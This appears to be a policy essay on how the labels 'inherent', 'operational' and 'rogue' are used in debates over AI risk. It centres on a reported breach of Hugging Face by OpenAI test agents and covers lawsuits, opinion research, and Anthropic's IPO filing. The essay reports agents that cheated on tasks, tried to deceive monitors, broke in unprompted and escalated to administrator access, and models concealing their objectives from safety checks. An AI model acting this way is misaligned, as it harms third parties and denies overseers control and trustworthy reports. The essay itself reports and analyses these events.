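Finally, Nguyen and colleagues warn that inquiries that start with why a model misbehaved "risk building the company's defense for it". Such an inquiry, they argue, soon turns to a new and poorly understood technology, and the company can then defend itself against a negligence claim by saying that nobody could have anticipated what happened. If investigators ask who decided to resume the tests on 7 July, and what that person knew, the case looks like an ordinary failure to act on a warning.

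This reverses the usual account of which side prefers which label. Here the critics insist that the failure was operational, because someone can be held responsible for an operational failure, whereas blaming the model helps the developer.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticise a United Nations scientific panel for treating the breach mainly as an alignment failure. They say the panel turned corporate misbehaviour into "a technical mystery requiring computational fixes". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has said that humanlike language about agents is an attempt to shield companies. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. That comparison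 is too simple for this breach, because nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

The lack of an instruction could help OpenAI under American hacking law. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that this law depends on a person's intent, and a company may have had none when its agents acted unprompted.

OpenAI's response to a lawsuit also fits the prediction. California sued the company 13 days after Nguyen and colleagues published their essay. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that a spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major lab had identified. Describing the problem as one that every lab faces makes it sound much less like one company's fault. The reply may still be accurate, since other labs have reported break-ins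 by their own models.

### Two causes at once

An obvious reply to Nguyen and colleagues is that the models' behaviour and the company's choices both caused the breach. OpenAI's agents would not have attacked Hugging Face the following week if the company had kept the tests closed after 5 July, but resuming the tests would probably have done no harm if the models had not learned to cheat their way past obstacles. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked about both causes in their letter to OpenAI, questioning how rigorously the company secured its tests and what guardrails can achieve at all.

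Nguyen and colleagues are right that people made the models, but people didn't necessarily choose how the models would behave. OpenAI rewarded cheating without meaning to. In OpenAI's logs, some agents joined the attack while others facing similar temptations declined, and one described what it saw on the message board as "clearly unethical". The decision to resume the tests applied to all of them, so it cannot explain that difference. Explaining it requires studying the models, which Nguyen and colleagues fear will distract investigators.

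Their claim that nobody has shown the agents to be uncontrollable is stronger. OpenAI's own results support it, since the company says its usual safeguards would have made an attack far less likely. But those results concern the models of mid-2026 and don't show whether the same safeguards would work on more capable ones.

Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, offers a way to combine the two causes, agreeing that talk of agents "going rogue" hides OpenAI's responsibility but also discussing how the agents behaved. Developers train agents to persist, and OpenAI gave these agents considerable freedom, which Singh calls "delegated discretion", to decide how to complete their tasks. Since a company decides how much discretion to delegate, evidence that its agents misuse that discretion strengthens the case against the company.

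In California's complaint, Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of developing "dangerous models that fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive their monitors. He argues that the company knew enough to take more care. Calling a model "misaligned" protects its developer only if the misalignment came as a surprise, and it is hard for OpenAI to claim surprise after May.

The company's best reply is that the warning never reached the leaders who handled the July alert. It says they did not know about the message board or understand its significance. In Mowshowitz's less generous account, the team that saw the agents' messages in May decided not to interfere or tell anyone more senior. Failing to pass on a warning is still the company's failure, but it is less serious than deciding to ignore one.

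Outsiders cannot yet settle this, because they know much more about the models than about the managers, and most of the evidence about management comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. But as Nguyen and colleagues point out, METR's report did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company investigated itself. These omissions are good support for their warning.

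Which cause a regulator blames also affects what it would fix. A regulator that looked only at management might require OpenAI to stop a test whenever an alert sounds, but leave customers with models that tend to cheat. If it looked only at the models, it might require better training but leave the company just as slow to act on a warning. Neither remedy would do much about the race between companies. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, Justin Cappos also blames that race for weak safety controls.

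### The official inquiries

State officials acted first. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that 15 attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to preserve its records. Alabama opened its own investigation on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, has since served a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Nguyen and colleagues also list inquiries in Montana and Florida.

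Senator Josh Hawley opened a subcommittee investigation in September and demanded internal communications by 1 October. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* quotes his question to Altman: "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" Hawley used "rogue", the word that Nguyen and colleagues reject, but he still blamed OpenAI's leaders, calling their decisions "reckless".

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies but declined to say more, according to *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026). The same day, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reported on a suit in which a nonprofit states that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

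California has gone furthest of the states. It began investigating in September, served a subpoena by early October, and sued on 16 November. Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he objects to. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports further allegations that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it then withheld details from the state. OpenAI says it has published detailed reports and cooperated constructively. As of early December, no court had tested these claims.

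Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

| Speaker | Stated cause | Party blamed | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Cheating and persistence, impossible tasks, missing safeguards, weak response to warnings | Its models and its own procedures | Its own repairs, with slower progress if safeguards fall behind |
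| Mowshowitz | A deeper problem than OpenAI recognises | OpenAI | A fuller report |
| Sanders and Casar | Technology that companies neither fully understand nor control | The companies and the "oligarchs" who run them | A ban on superintelligence and a pause for other advanced AI |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Failed safeguards and management's decisions | OpenAI's decision-makers | Investigations that start with those decisions |
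| Singh | Discretion that OpenAI gave its agents, under conditions it created | OpenAI | Evaluators with wider scope, and duties on companies to respond |
| Blumenthal | Agents "going rogue" and too little independent accountability | OpenAI | Mandatory independent audits |
| California | Dangerous models without the necessary safeguards | OpenAI | Court-ordered changes and surrender of profits |
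| Delangue, for Hugging Face | An unprecedented attack by autonomous agents | OpenAI, by implication | Disclosure and computing power for defence |

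## Whether the labels change what the public wants

Anyone who calls an incident like the Hugging Face breach a loss of control, or a management failure, presumably hopes the label will affect what people want done about it. Psychologists have known for decades that people want stricter rules for dangers they think nobody can control, but it is much less certain that a speaker can create that demand by choosing a label.

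### Slovic's work on perceived risk

In "Perception of Risk" (Science, 1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed research on why people fear some hazards much more than others. Researchers had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on characteristics such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether anyone can control the danger, and whether it could kill many people at once. They then used a statistical technique called factor analysis to group characteristics whose ratings rose and fell together. The most important group, which Slovic called dread, included lack of control, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more strictly people wanted governments to regulate it.

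*Rating the Risks*, an earlier study by Slovic's team, shows how far these judgements can depart from a count of deaths. Three groups of laypeople and one group of experts rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies, giving the least risky a score of 10 and scoring the others in proportion. The experts' scores correlated closely with estimates of annual deaths, but the laypeople's correlated only moderately. Nuclear power was rated at or near the worst end of every scale, including those for involuntary, uncontrollable and catastrophic risk. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected it to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year. A government-commissioned safety study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, a figure that leaves out later deaths from cancer.

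Pause advocates describe superintelligence in much the same terms, as uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed on people who never agreed to it. But Slovic's findings are correlations. His studies did not compare people who were told that engineers could control nuclear power with people who were told they could not. People who already disliked nuclear power may have rated it badly on everything. Lack of control also correlated with the other features of dread, so a developer who persuaded people that a hazard was controllable might still face demands for strict rules because it could kill so many.

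Surveys about AI have the same limitation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that people who thought current rules too lax had a 59.8 percent probability of strongly fearing that AI was becoming uncontrollable, compared with 28.7 percent for people who thought the rules appropriate. The fear may lead people to want stricter rules, or seeing weak rules may make them afraid. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked respondents to choose between packages of regulation with different features. Those who considered AI unpredictable more strongly preferred safety-oriented packages. The researchers varied the packages but not the respondents' beliefs about AI, so the study can't show whether those beliefs caused the preference.

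### Experiments on warnings

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, controlled what people read in three online experiments in 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest were in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about its present harms or about its benefits, or, in a control group, read none.

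The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise was 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The studies found little sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms. In the second study, ratings of how serious those harms would be fell by 0.42 points out of ten, which narrowly missed significance after correction. The third study found no such fall. Participants in all groups thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

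These results suggest that warnings about extinction do not crowd out concern about bias or job losses, at least shortly after people read them. They provide much less evidence about which remedies people want. The second study also measured support for AI policies, but the article focuses on whether the warnings distract people from other risks. The existential headlines differed from the others in subject as well as in how controllable they made AI seem, so the experiments could not test the inherent label separately.

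*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closer. In the study, 97 Americans read articles warning of catastrophic risks, including one that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The data were about 37 times as likely if their confidence had changed as if it had not. Campaigners who want half-measures to look futile would welcome this result. But the readers did not blame developers any more than before, and the evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control was inconclusive. The study was also small and had no comparison group that read nothing, and some topics were covered by different questions before and after the reading.

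Their main experiment bears on the complaint by Nguyen and colleagues that words such as "rogue" shift blame from companies to models. Another 718 participants read articles about language models or recommendation systems. The articles described nobody fully understanding how models "think and make the decisions they do" or, in a less humanlike version, nobody understanding "the mechanisms behind them". The humanlike wording made little or no difference to how participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms. This is evidence against a large immediate effect, but the articles were neutral explanations, and "rogue" in a report of a real break-in is a much stronger word. The researchers also allow that repeated exposure might have an effect that one session cannot detect.

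These results suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. This fits Carro and Lagnado's finding that people judged blame differently depending on who had chosen the harmful method. The labels "inherent" and "operational" also differ in substance, so they could well have more effect than humanlike wording did.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment showing that people care about control even when AI is useful. Telling participants about AI's benefits in routine government tasks raised their trust in government but reduced their sense of control. When the researchers drew attention to the tensions of delegating decisions to AI, trust fell below its level for purely human administration. The participants were judging officials who use AI, though, and people might react differently to the company that built it.

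### Tests of campaign messages

Campaigners have run their own tests, mainly to find out which arguments work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a list of 18. Respondents picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk did worst overall. The researchers want to mobilise the public on AI risk, so the result was unwelcome to many of their allies, which makes it a little more credible. But they measured which messages people preferred, and an unpopular message can still change someone's mind.

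Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August, in which participants reacted to scripts as they listened. The first script supported fears of catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face breach and reported "a sizable persuasive effect". It published no figures, and it had also changed other parts of the script, so the breach may not explain the whole effect. The summary does not name a client.

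The successful script used both labels. It said AI could threaten people on its own, but it also blamed companies for not taking safety seriously and called for government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch". In the first round, participants had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If the wider public feels the same way, campaigners may not need the inherent label to win support for moderate regulation, though they might still need it for a ban.

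A University of Maryland survey (2025) gave respondents arguments for and against regulating AI. They were receptive to the argument that regulation would harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favoured five regulatory proposals. The questionnaire from the university's Program for Public Consultation (2025) described some of the dangers as "long term or hypothetical", so this support did not depend on frightening wording.

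### An experiment that would isolate the labels

None of these studies varies only whether people are told that an AI risk is avoidable, and no published experiment appears to have done so. One reason is that the word "inherent" may make a danger sound larger as well as harder to prevent, and an experiment would have to separate these effects.

Suppose all the participants in a study read about the same AI system, which currently had a 10 percent chance of causing a serious accident. One group would be told that the best available precautions could reduce the chance to 1 percent, and the other that they could reduce it only to 9 percent. Participants would then say who was to blame and choose among self-governance, liability, licensing, a moratorium and a prohibition. Since the current risk and the harm were the same for both groups, any difference in their answers would come from how much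 of the risk was avoidable.

The researchers would also need to test the labels. Within each group, some participants would read only the figures, while others would also read that experts called the risk "inherent" or "operational". If the figures changed people's choices but the labels had no further effect, the public would be responding to information. If the labels changed choices even when they contradicted the figures, a speaker could gain from a misleading label. A third label, "unsolved", would be worth adding because developers and campaigners both use it.

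The experiment would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in support for a ban from 50 to 55 percent. Researchers should also question participants again some weeks later, after the other side has had a chance to reply.

### What polls ask

Polls cannot isolate the effect of the labels either, but they show that support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters that the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit, conducted itself in June. The full wording, given in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), describes the "ban" as a moratorium that makes it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17. When the alternative was mandatory guardrails, only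 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the guardrails.

| Sponsor and date | Key words of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban "for the time being", or "no regulation" with users responsible for illegal activity | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| The same poll | The same ban, or "regulatory guardrails" | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
| The same poll | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them" | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
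| Verasight, a polling firm, summer 2025 | "A temporary pause" on AI that outperforms people at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place" | 67% favour, 16% oppose |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe | 64% support |
| Associated Press and NORC, October 2026 | Whether AI is developing "too fast", "too slow" or "about right" | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |

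The guardrails question assumes that guardrails would address extreme risks, including by preventing AI "from evading human control". Anyone who accepts that has little reason to want a ban. MIRI would object that nobody knows how to build such guardrails, and the 66 percent might shrink if voters heard that objection. The ban option also benefits from an assumption, because it implies that research can eventually prove a system safe.

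Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) attributes the proposed pause to "some experts", which may have made it more attractive. That pause is tied to new regulation, so respondents could support it because they thought companies were careless. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about a pause until safety is proven, which is closer to what it campaigns for. It also found 73 percent support for "slow, heavily regulated" development, so many respondents must have supported both, though they are different remedies. A sponsor could truthfully publicise either figure.

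Far fewer people seem to want a permanent halt. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, an article on the institute's October 2025 statement, reports that 30 percent of Americans thought superhuman AI should never be developed. News organisations' own polls found similar views. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, yet want to slow development without stopping it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, so they presumably think this is possible.

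Many people also distrust companies. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 80 percent supported federal power to block a risky system. Asked about industry-drafted rules, 43 percent thought they were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9 percent thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. The operational label may therefore win developers less support for self-governance than they hope.

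Years of argument have not steadily raised public concern. The Pew Research Center (2026), which the Pew Charitable Trusts largely fund, has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share answering "more concerned" rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, and was 52 percent again in June 2026. The rise coincided with both ChatGPT's early success and the first prominent warnings of extinction, so it is hard to say which caused it. The latest survey came before the Hugging Face breach.

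### How people talk about AI

Poll respondents choose between two short paragraphs, but people who read newspapers and social media encounter several disputes about AI at once. Anthis and colleagues grouped articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 into topics, then asked AI professionals how the topics were related. They found three main debates: whether AI is a tool or a kind of mind, whether developers design it from the top down or its abilities emerge as they add computing power, and how people should use it, especially whether to speed up or slow down its development.

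Each of these debates could affect how people interpret the labels "inherent" and "operational", though none is about that distinction. A person who thinks developers design AI deliberately will probably expect them to find and correct a fault. Someone who thinks its abilities emerge from training may more easily believe that care is not enough to prevent faults. The researchers also warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people default to a familiar frame. The public could easily take a claim such as "inherent in present methods, but perhaps not in future ones" to mean "uncontrollable".

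The study shows which ideas circulate, but it was not designed to measure their effect on policy preferences. The interviews were with professionals, so the articles and posts are better evidence of how ordinary people talk. Those articles and posts predate the incidents and slowdown proposals of 2026.

### Effects on legislators

Even if a label changed public opinion, legislators might not respond. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters placed AI among their top two issues. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that elites and institutions mostly determine policy when the public doesn't see an issue as important. They therefore want campaigns to focus on jobs and children,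 which might put more pressure on politicians than a frightening but remote danger.

Legislators also hear directly from lobbyists, experts and companies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open whether stories of extinction affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such stories can narrow the policies a government considers, but they base this on their interpretation of three texts and did not measure any government's response. They also describe a study of 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act, in which groups framed their concerns differently and disagreed with lawmakers about how AI's characteristics should inform regulation. The study is good evidence that lobbying groups choose different frames, but not that those frames influenced lawmakers.

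Two experiments with politicians come closer, though neither tested these labels. In "Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting" (Policy Studies Journal, 2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators. Messages built around a story engaged the legislators about as well as messages containing expert information. Engagement meant actions such as opening a link, which takes much less commitment than voting for a ban. In "Nonrepresentative Representatives" (American Political Science Review, 2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians' choices about risk depended strongly on how the researchers framed the options, so politicians also seem to be subject to the effect that Kahneman and Tversky found.

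## How to tell a strategic label from a sincere one

Wording seems to sway politicians as well as the public, so listeners have reason to ask why a speaker chose a particular label. When AI executives warned about their own systems in September 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the executives had to gain. Their motives might explain why they gave the warnings, but would not show whether the warnings were true.

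### Motive and truth

People on both sides dismiss their opponents by pointing to motives. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) lists conflict of interest among the reasons researchers and executives play down the danger of AI, and compares them to tobacco companies that told the public cigarettes were safe. Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, makes nearly the opposite accusation. According to Swoboda and colleagues, she sees talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. If both accusations are fair, people in the industry have reasons both to deny the danger and to advertise it, so no one can judge how large the danger is from their motives.

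Tobacco companies denied that smoking causes cancer, and researchers showed they were wrong by studying smokers. Profit explains why the companies denied it, but doesn't affect whether smoking is dangerous.

A speaker's motive matters more when they offer only testimony than when they offer an argument. Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, has argued that doomsday scenarios require many conditions and fail unless all of them are met. Yampolskiy attributes such doubts partly to profession, saying that members of sceptics' organisations are inclined to question everything. But anyone can check Shermer's argument without knowing his job, by listing the conditions and asking whether disaster could happen another way.

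Testimony requires the listener to rely on the speaker. When Anthropic rated severe, undiscovered misalignment in its models "very unlikely", outsiders could examine some of the evidence but had to trust the company for the rest. A speaker's stake in the matter justifies giving such testimony less weight to the extent that the speaker would have said the same thing if it were false.

A sincere speaker can also be wrong. Yampolskiy quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. Such a man believes what he says, so he is not lying. Speakers may also believe a label they chose for its effect, so a label can be both strategic and sincere.

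### An example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a statement should shift a listener's opinion. In an example with invented numbers, a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a hazard is inherent, which is odds of 3 to 7, and the developer knows whether it is. The developer says "operational" 95 percent of the time if the hazard is operational and 80 percent of the time if it is inherent. Otherwise the developer says "inherent".

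The listener updates the odds that the hazard is inherent by multiplying them by the chance of hearing the statement if the hazard is inherent, divided by the chance of hearing it if the hazard is operational. For the statement "operational", this ratio is 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84. The odds fall to about 2.5 to 7, which lowers the probability that the hazard is inherent from 30 percent to about 27 percent. The listener learns little because the developer would probably have said "operational" in either case.

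For the statement "inherent", the ratio is 0.20 / 0.05, or 4, which raises the odds to 12 to 7, a probability of 63 percent. The same biased speaker is therefore much more informative when speaking against their own interest.

That result assumes the developer rarely gains from a false alarm. If alarming talk also sells products, as those who accuse developers of hype claim, false claims of "inherent" might rise from 5 percent to 15 percent. The multiplier then drops to 0.20 / 0.15, or 1.33, and hearing "inherent" raises the listener's estimate only to 36 percent. The warning is still weak evidence of danger. It would become evidence of safety only if the developer said "inherent" more often when it was false than when it was true.

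The same reasoning applies to a campaign that nearly always says "inherent". Suppose it uses that label 98 percent of the time when the risk is inherent and 90 percent of the time when it is not.

| Speaker | Says "inherent" when true | Says "inherent" when false | Listener's estimate after "inherent" | Listener's estimate after "operational" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20% | 5% | 63% | 27% |
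| Developer whose warnings also sell products | 20% | 15% | 36% | 29% |
| Campaign | 98% | 90% | 32% | 8% |

The campaign's usual message barely changes the listener's estimate of the chance that a hazard is inherent, but if the campaign ever conceded that the hazard was operational, the estimate should fall to 8 percent. If the first developer says "operational" and the campaign says "inherent," as they usually do, the estimate ends up at about 28 percent, close to where it started. This assumes that neither influenced the other.

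Nobody knows the real percentages, and a listener who already distrusts developers will probably guess percentages that justify that distrust, so it helps to choose the figures before hearing what the speaker says.

### How much a biased speaker can convey

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied a related problem in "Strategic Information Transmission" (Econometrica, 1982). In their model, a speaker knows something that a listener needs to make a decision, but the two want somewhat different decisions. Sending a message does not directly affect either party's payoff, and the listener cannot check what the speaker says. Crawford and Sobel found that the speaker can convey less information the further the two parties' interests diverge.

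Suppose a hazard's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a legislator wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger warrants. A campaign knows the danger but always wants a rule 10 points stricter. The legislator cannot trust an exact figure from the campaign, because the campaign would exaggerate. At best, the legislator can learn whether the danger is above or below 30, and will then set the rule at 65 or 15, the middle of each range. If the danger is exactly 30, the campaign wants a rule of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. If the danger is lower, the campaign prefers 15, and if it is higher, the campaign prefers 65, so the campaign has no reason to lie about the range.

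If the campaign wanted a rule only 5 points stricter, it could credibly distinguish three ranges. If it wanted a rule 25 or more points stricter, the legislator could learn nothing from the campaign. The results are mirrored for a developer who wants laxer rules, so a 10-point gap puts the dividing line at 70 instead of 30.

The key factor in this model is how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's, which varies by hazard. A company may profit from a browser that exposes its customers to theft, but its executives would die in an extinction along with everyone else. Their interests are therefore closer to the public's on extinction than on theft, though they might still accept a larger risk of extinction than the public would because they stand to gain so much if things go well.

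Sincere labels are easier to identify in actual debates than in the model's worst case, because listeners can compare what a speaker tells different people at different times. Speakers can also show they are sincere by giving up something valuable.

### Does the label change with the audience?

Yampolskiy writes that oil companies rejected public concern about climate change despite knowing better. Outsiders seldom see what a company knows in private, but they can compare what it tells investors with what it tells customers and lawmakers.

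A company must register its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, before offering them to the American public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. According to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), 93 of its 335 pages are risk factors. Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) puts that section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public.

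Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In Ortutay's account, the warning applies if people develop and operate such systems without enough safeguards and oversight, which makes it operational in form. Other passages come closer to calling the danger unsolved. Anthropic wrote that because its models now contribute to its research, AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. The company said its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

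Customers and the public heard more about safeguards. Ortutay notes that Anthropic seeks business customers by stressing safety. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned in September, the company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy. Lawmakers received the draft bill, which would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent risk. The government would struggle to prove this if the developer itself were losing the ability to measure its models' alignment.

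Anthropic's accounts of the break-ins by its Claude models make a cleaner comparison, because they describe the same events to different audiences. Congress received a more purely operational account than the public did. Mills reports that investors learned how one model had used a password it found to become an administrator and reach someone's personal information. But Anthropic also told them it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. These accounts are compatible, since a model can break into a computer to finish the task it was given. Still, the emphasis changed as one would expect given Anthropic's interests.

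Mills calls the filing's risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic downplayed the danger, mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as a prosaic problem. Both descriptions may be fair, because the filing is extreme compared with other companies' filings but mild compared with Dario Amodei's own estimate, which Nolan gives as a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity. A warning that AI "could" do so is consistent with both that estimate and a chance of one in a million.

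### What securities law rewards

What a company tells investors is a poor guide to what it really thinks. Under American law, a company can be liable to people who buy its shares if its registration statement leaves out an important risk, even innocently, whereas listing a danger that never materialises usually does it little harm. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings, as saying that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. A warning that lawyers would include whether or not managers believed it should hardly change a reader's opinion.

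Anthropic had another reason to mention extinction. Before the filing became public, The State of AI, a commentary site, pointed out that if the company played down the danger, its head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, would be on record contradicting it. The site also noted that securities law is written as if the worst outcome is financial, so lawyers have no standard wording for a disaster that kills the investors.

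The law can also discourage candour, because a claimant could quote an admitted flaw in court. A company therefore has reason to describe broad dangers at length and its own faults vaguely. This makes the details of the break-ins better evidence of what Anthropic believes than its general warning about humanity. A lawyer might add the warning as a precaution, but the details describe particular events that others could confirm or dispute.

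Annual reports show a similar pattern. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies in the United States. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. The researchers also classified 444 statements from 50 companies. The ten largest technology firms often attributed societal harms to third parties, such as people who misuse a model, and rarely acknowledged their own role as developers. Meta, for example, said it might lack "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" that use its AI. Companies outside the technology industry wrote more often about technical limitations, such as bias and opacity.

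One would expect that difference if sellers prefer to blame a hazard on the customer's use and buyers prefer to blame it on the product. But the sample is small, and much of the language was boilerplate. None of the 50 companies disclosed a risk from dangerous AI capabilities, though they may have seen one, because the law requires companies to report only risks that matter to their business or investors.

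Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked beyond these filings, at 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among the top 100 were 13 developers of general-purpose AI. Eleven of those developers acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only two acknowledged misalignment. None of the top 100 acknowledged the danger of companies racing at the expense of safety, although Meta's chief AI scientist would sign a petition about competitive pressure a few months later. Nor did companies tend to acknowledge the risks that experts rated most severe. Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet listed, so the study left them out. (Some companies in the sample help to fund the researchers' group, MIT FutureTech. That interest would predict a kinder verdict, which makes this one more believable.)

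Readers can apply the same test to campaigns. ControlAI tells visitors to its website's front page, *Superintelligent AI*, that AI poses an extinction risk and that banning superintelligence can prevent it. The group sought the same ban in the bill it drafted for the British Parliament. Its label is consistent, but as in the Bayesian example, a message that never varies gives readers little information.

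The Future of Life Institute is less consistent. It called for a halt to superintelligence and later gave state legislators a liability bill that referred to "preventable" harms. These positions don't contradict each other, because the halt concerned systems that do not exist yet and the bill concerned products. It would be more suspicious if a group told donors that a hazard was uncontrollable and told legislators that the same hazard was preventable.

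### Does it change when interests change?

This test can be applied to people who leave a company. Swoboda and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could speak freely. This suggests that employment can keep people quiet, so the silence of those who remain is weak evidence that they see no danger. On leaving Anthropic, Coxon accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger backed Coxon's comments while still working at Anthropic, which is harder to explain by a change of interest.

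Companies are harder to judge, because their interests and the evidence often change together. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, critics accuse Anthropic of opposing enforcement before harm occurs while cultivating an image as a supporter of strong oversight. They also say it quietly weakened its scaling policy, for instance by dropping a commitment to plan for pauses. Growing commercial pressure would explain both. But Amodei attributes his later move towards binding regulation to better evidence about the risks. A critic who relies on timing has to show that the company changed its position when its interests changed and the evidence did not.

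Lawsuits can help distinguish strategic labels from sincere ones. OpenAI listed its own failures in the Hugging Face breach in August, then stressed an industry-wide challenge after California sued. Little about the breach had changed in between, but the company now had a lawsuit to defend.

Anthropic's interests changed when it sold shares to the public in November. Its founders kept control of 50.1 percent of the votes on most stockholder matters, which limits pressure from new investors, although the founders may also care about the share price. In early December, Jared Kaplan was still citing uncertainty about alignment as a reason for restraint. A few weeks is too short to test whether that position is sincere, and statements made after a bad quarter would be better evidence.

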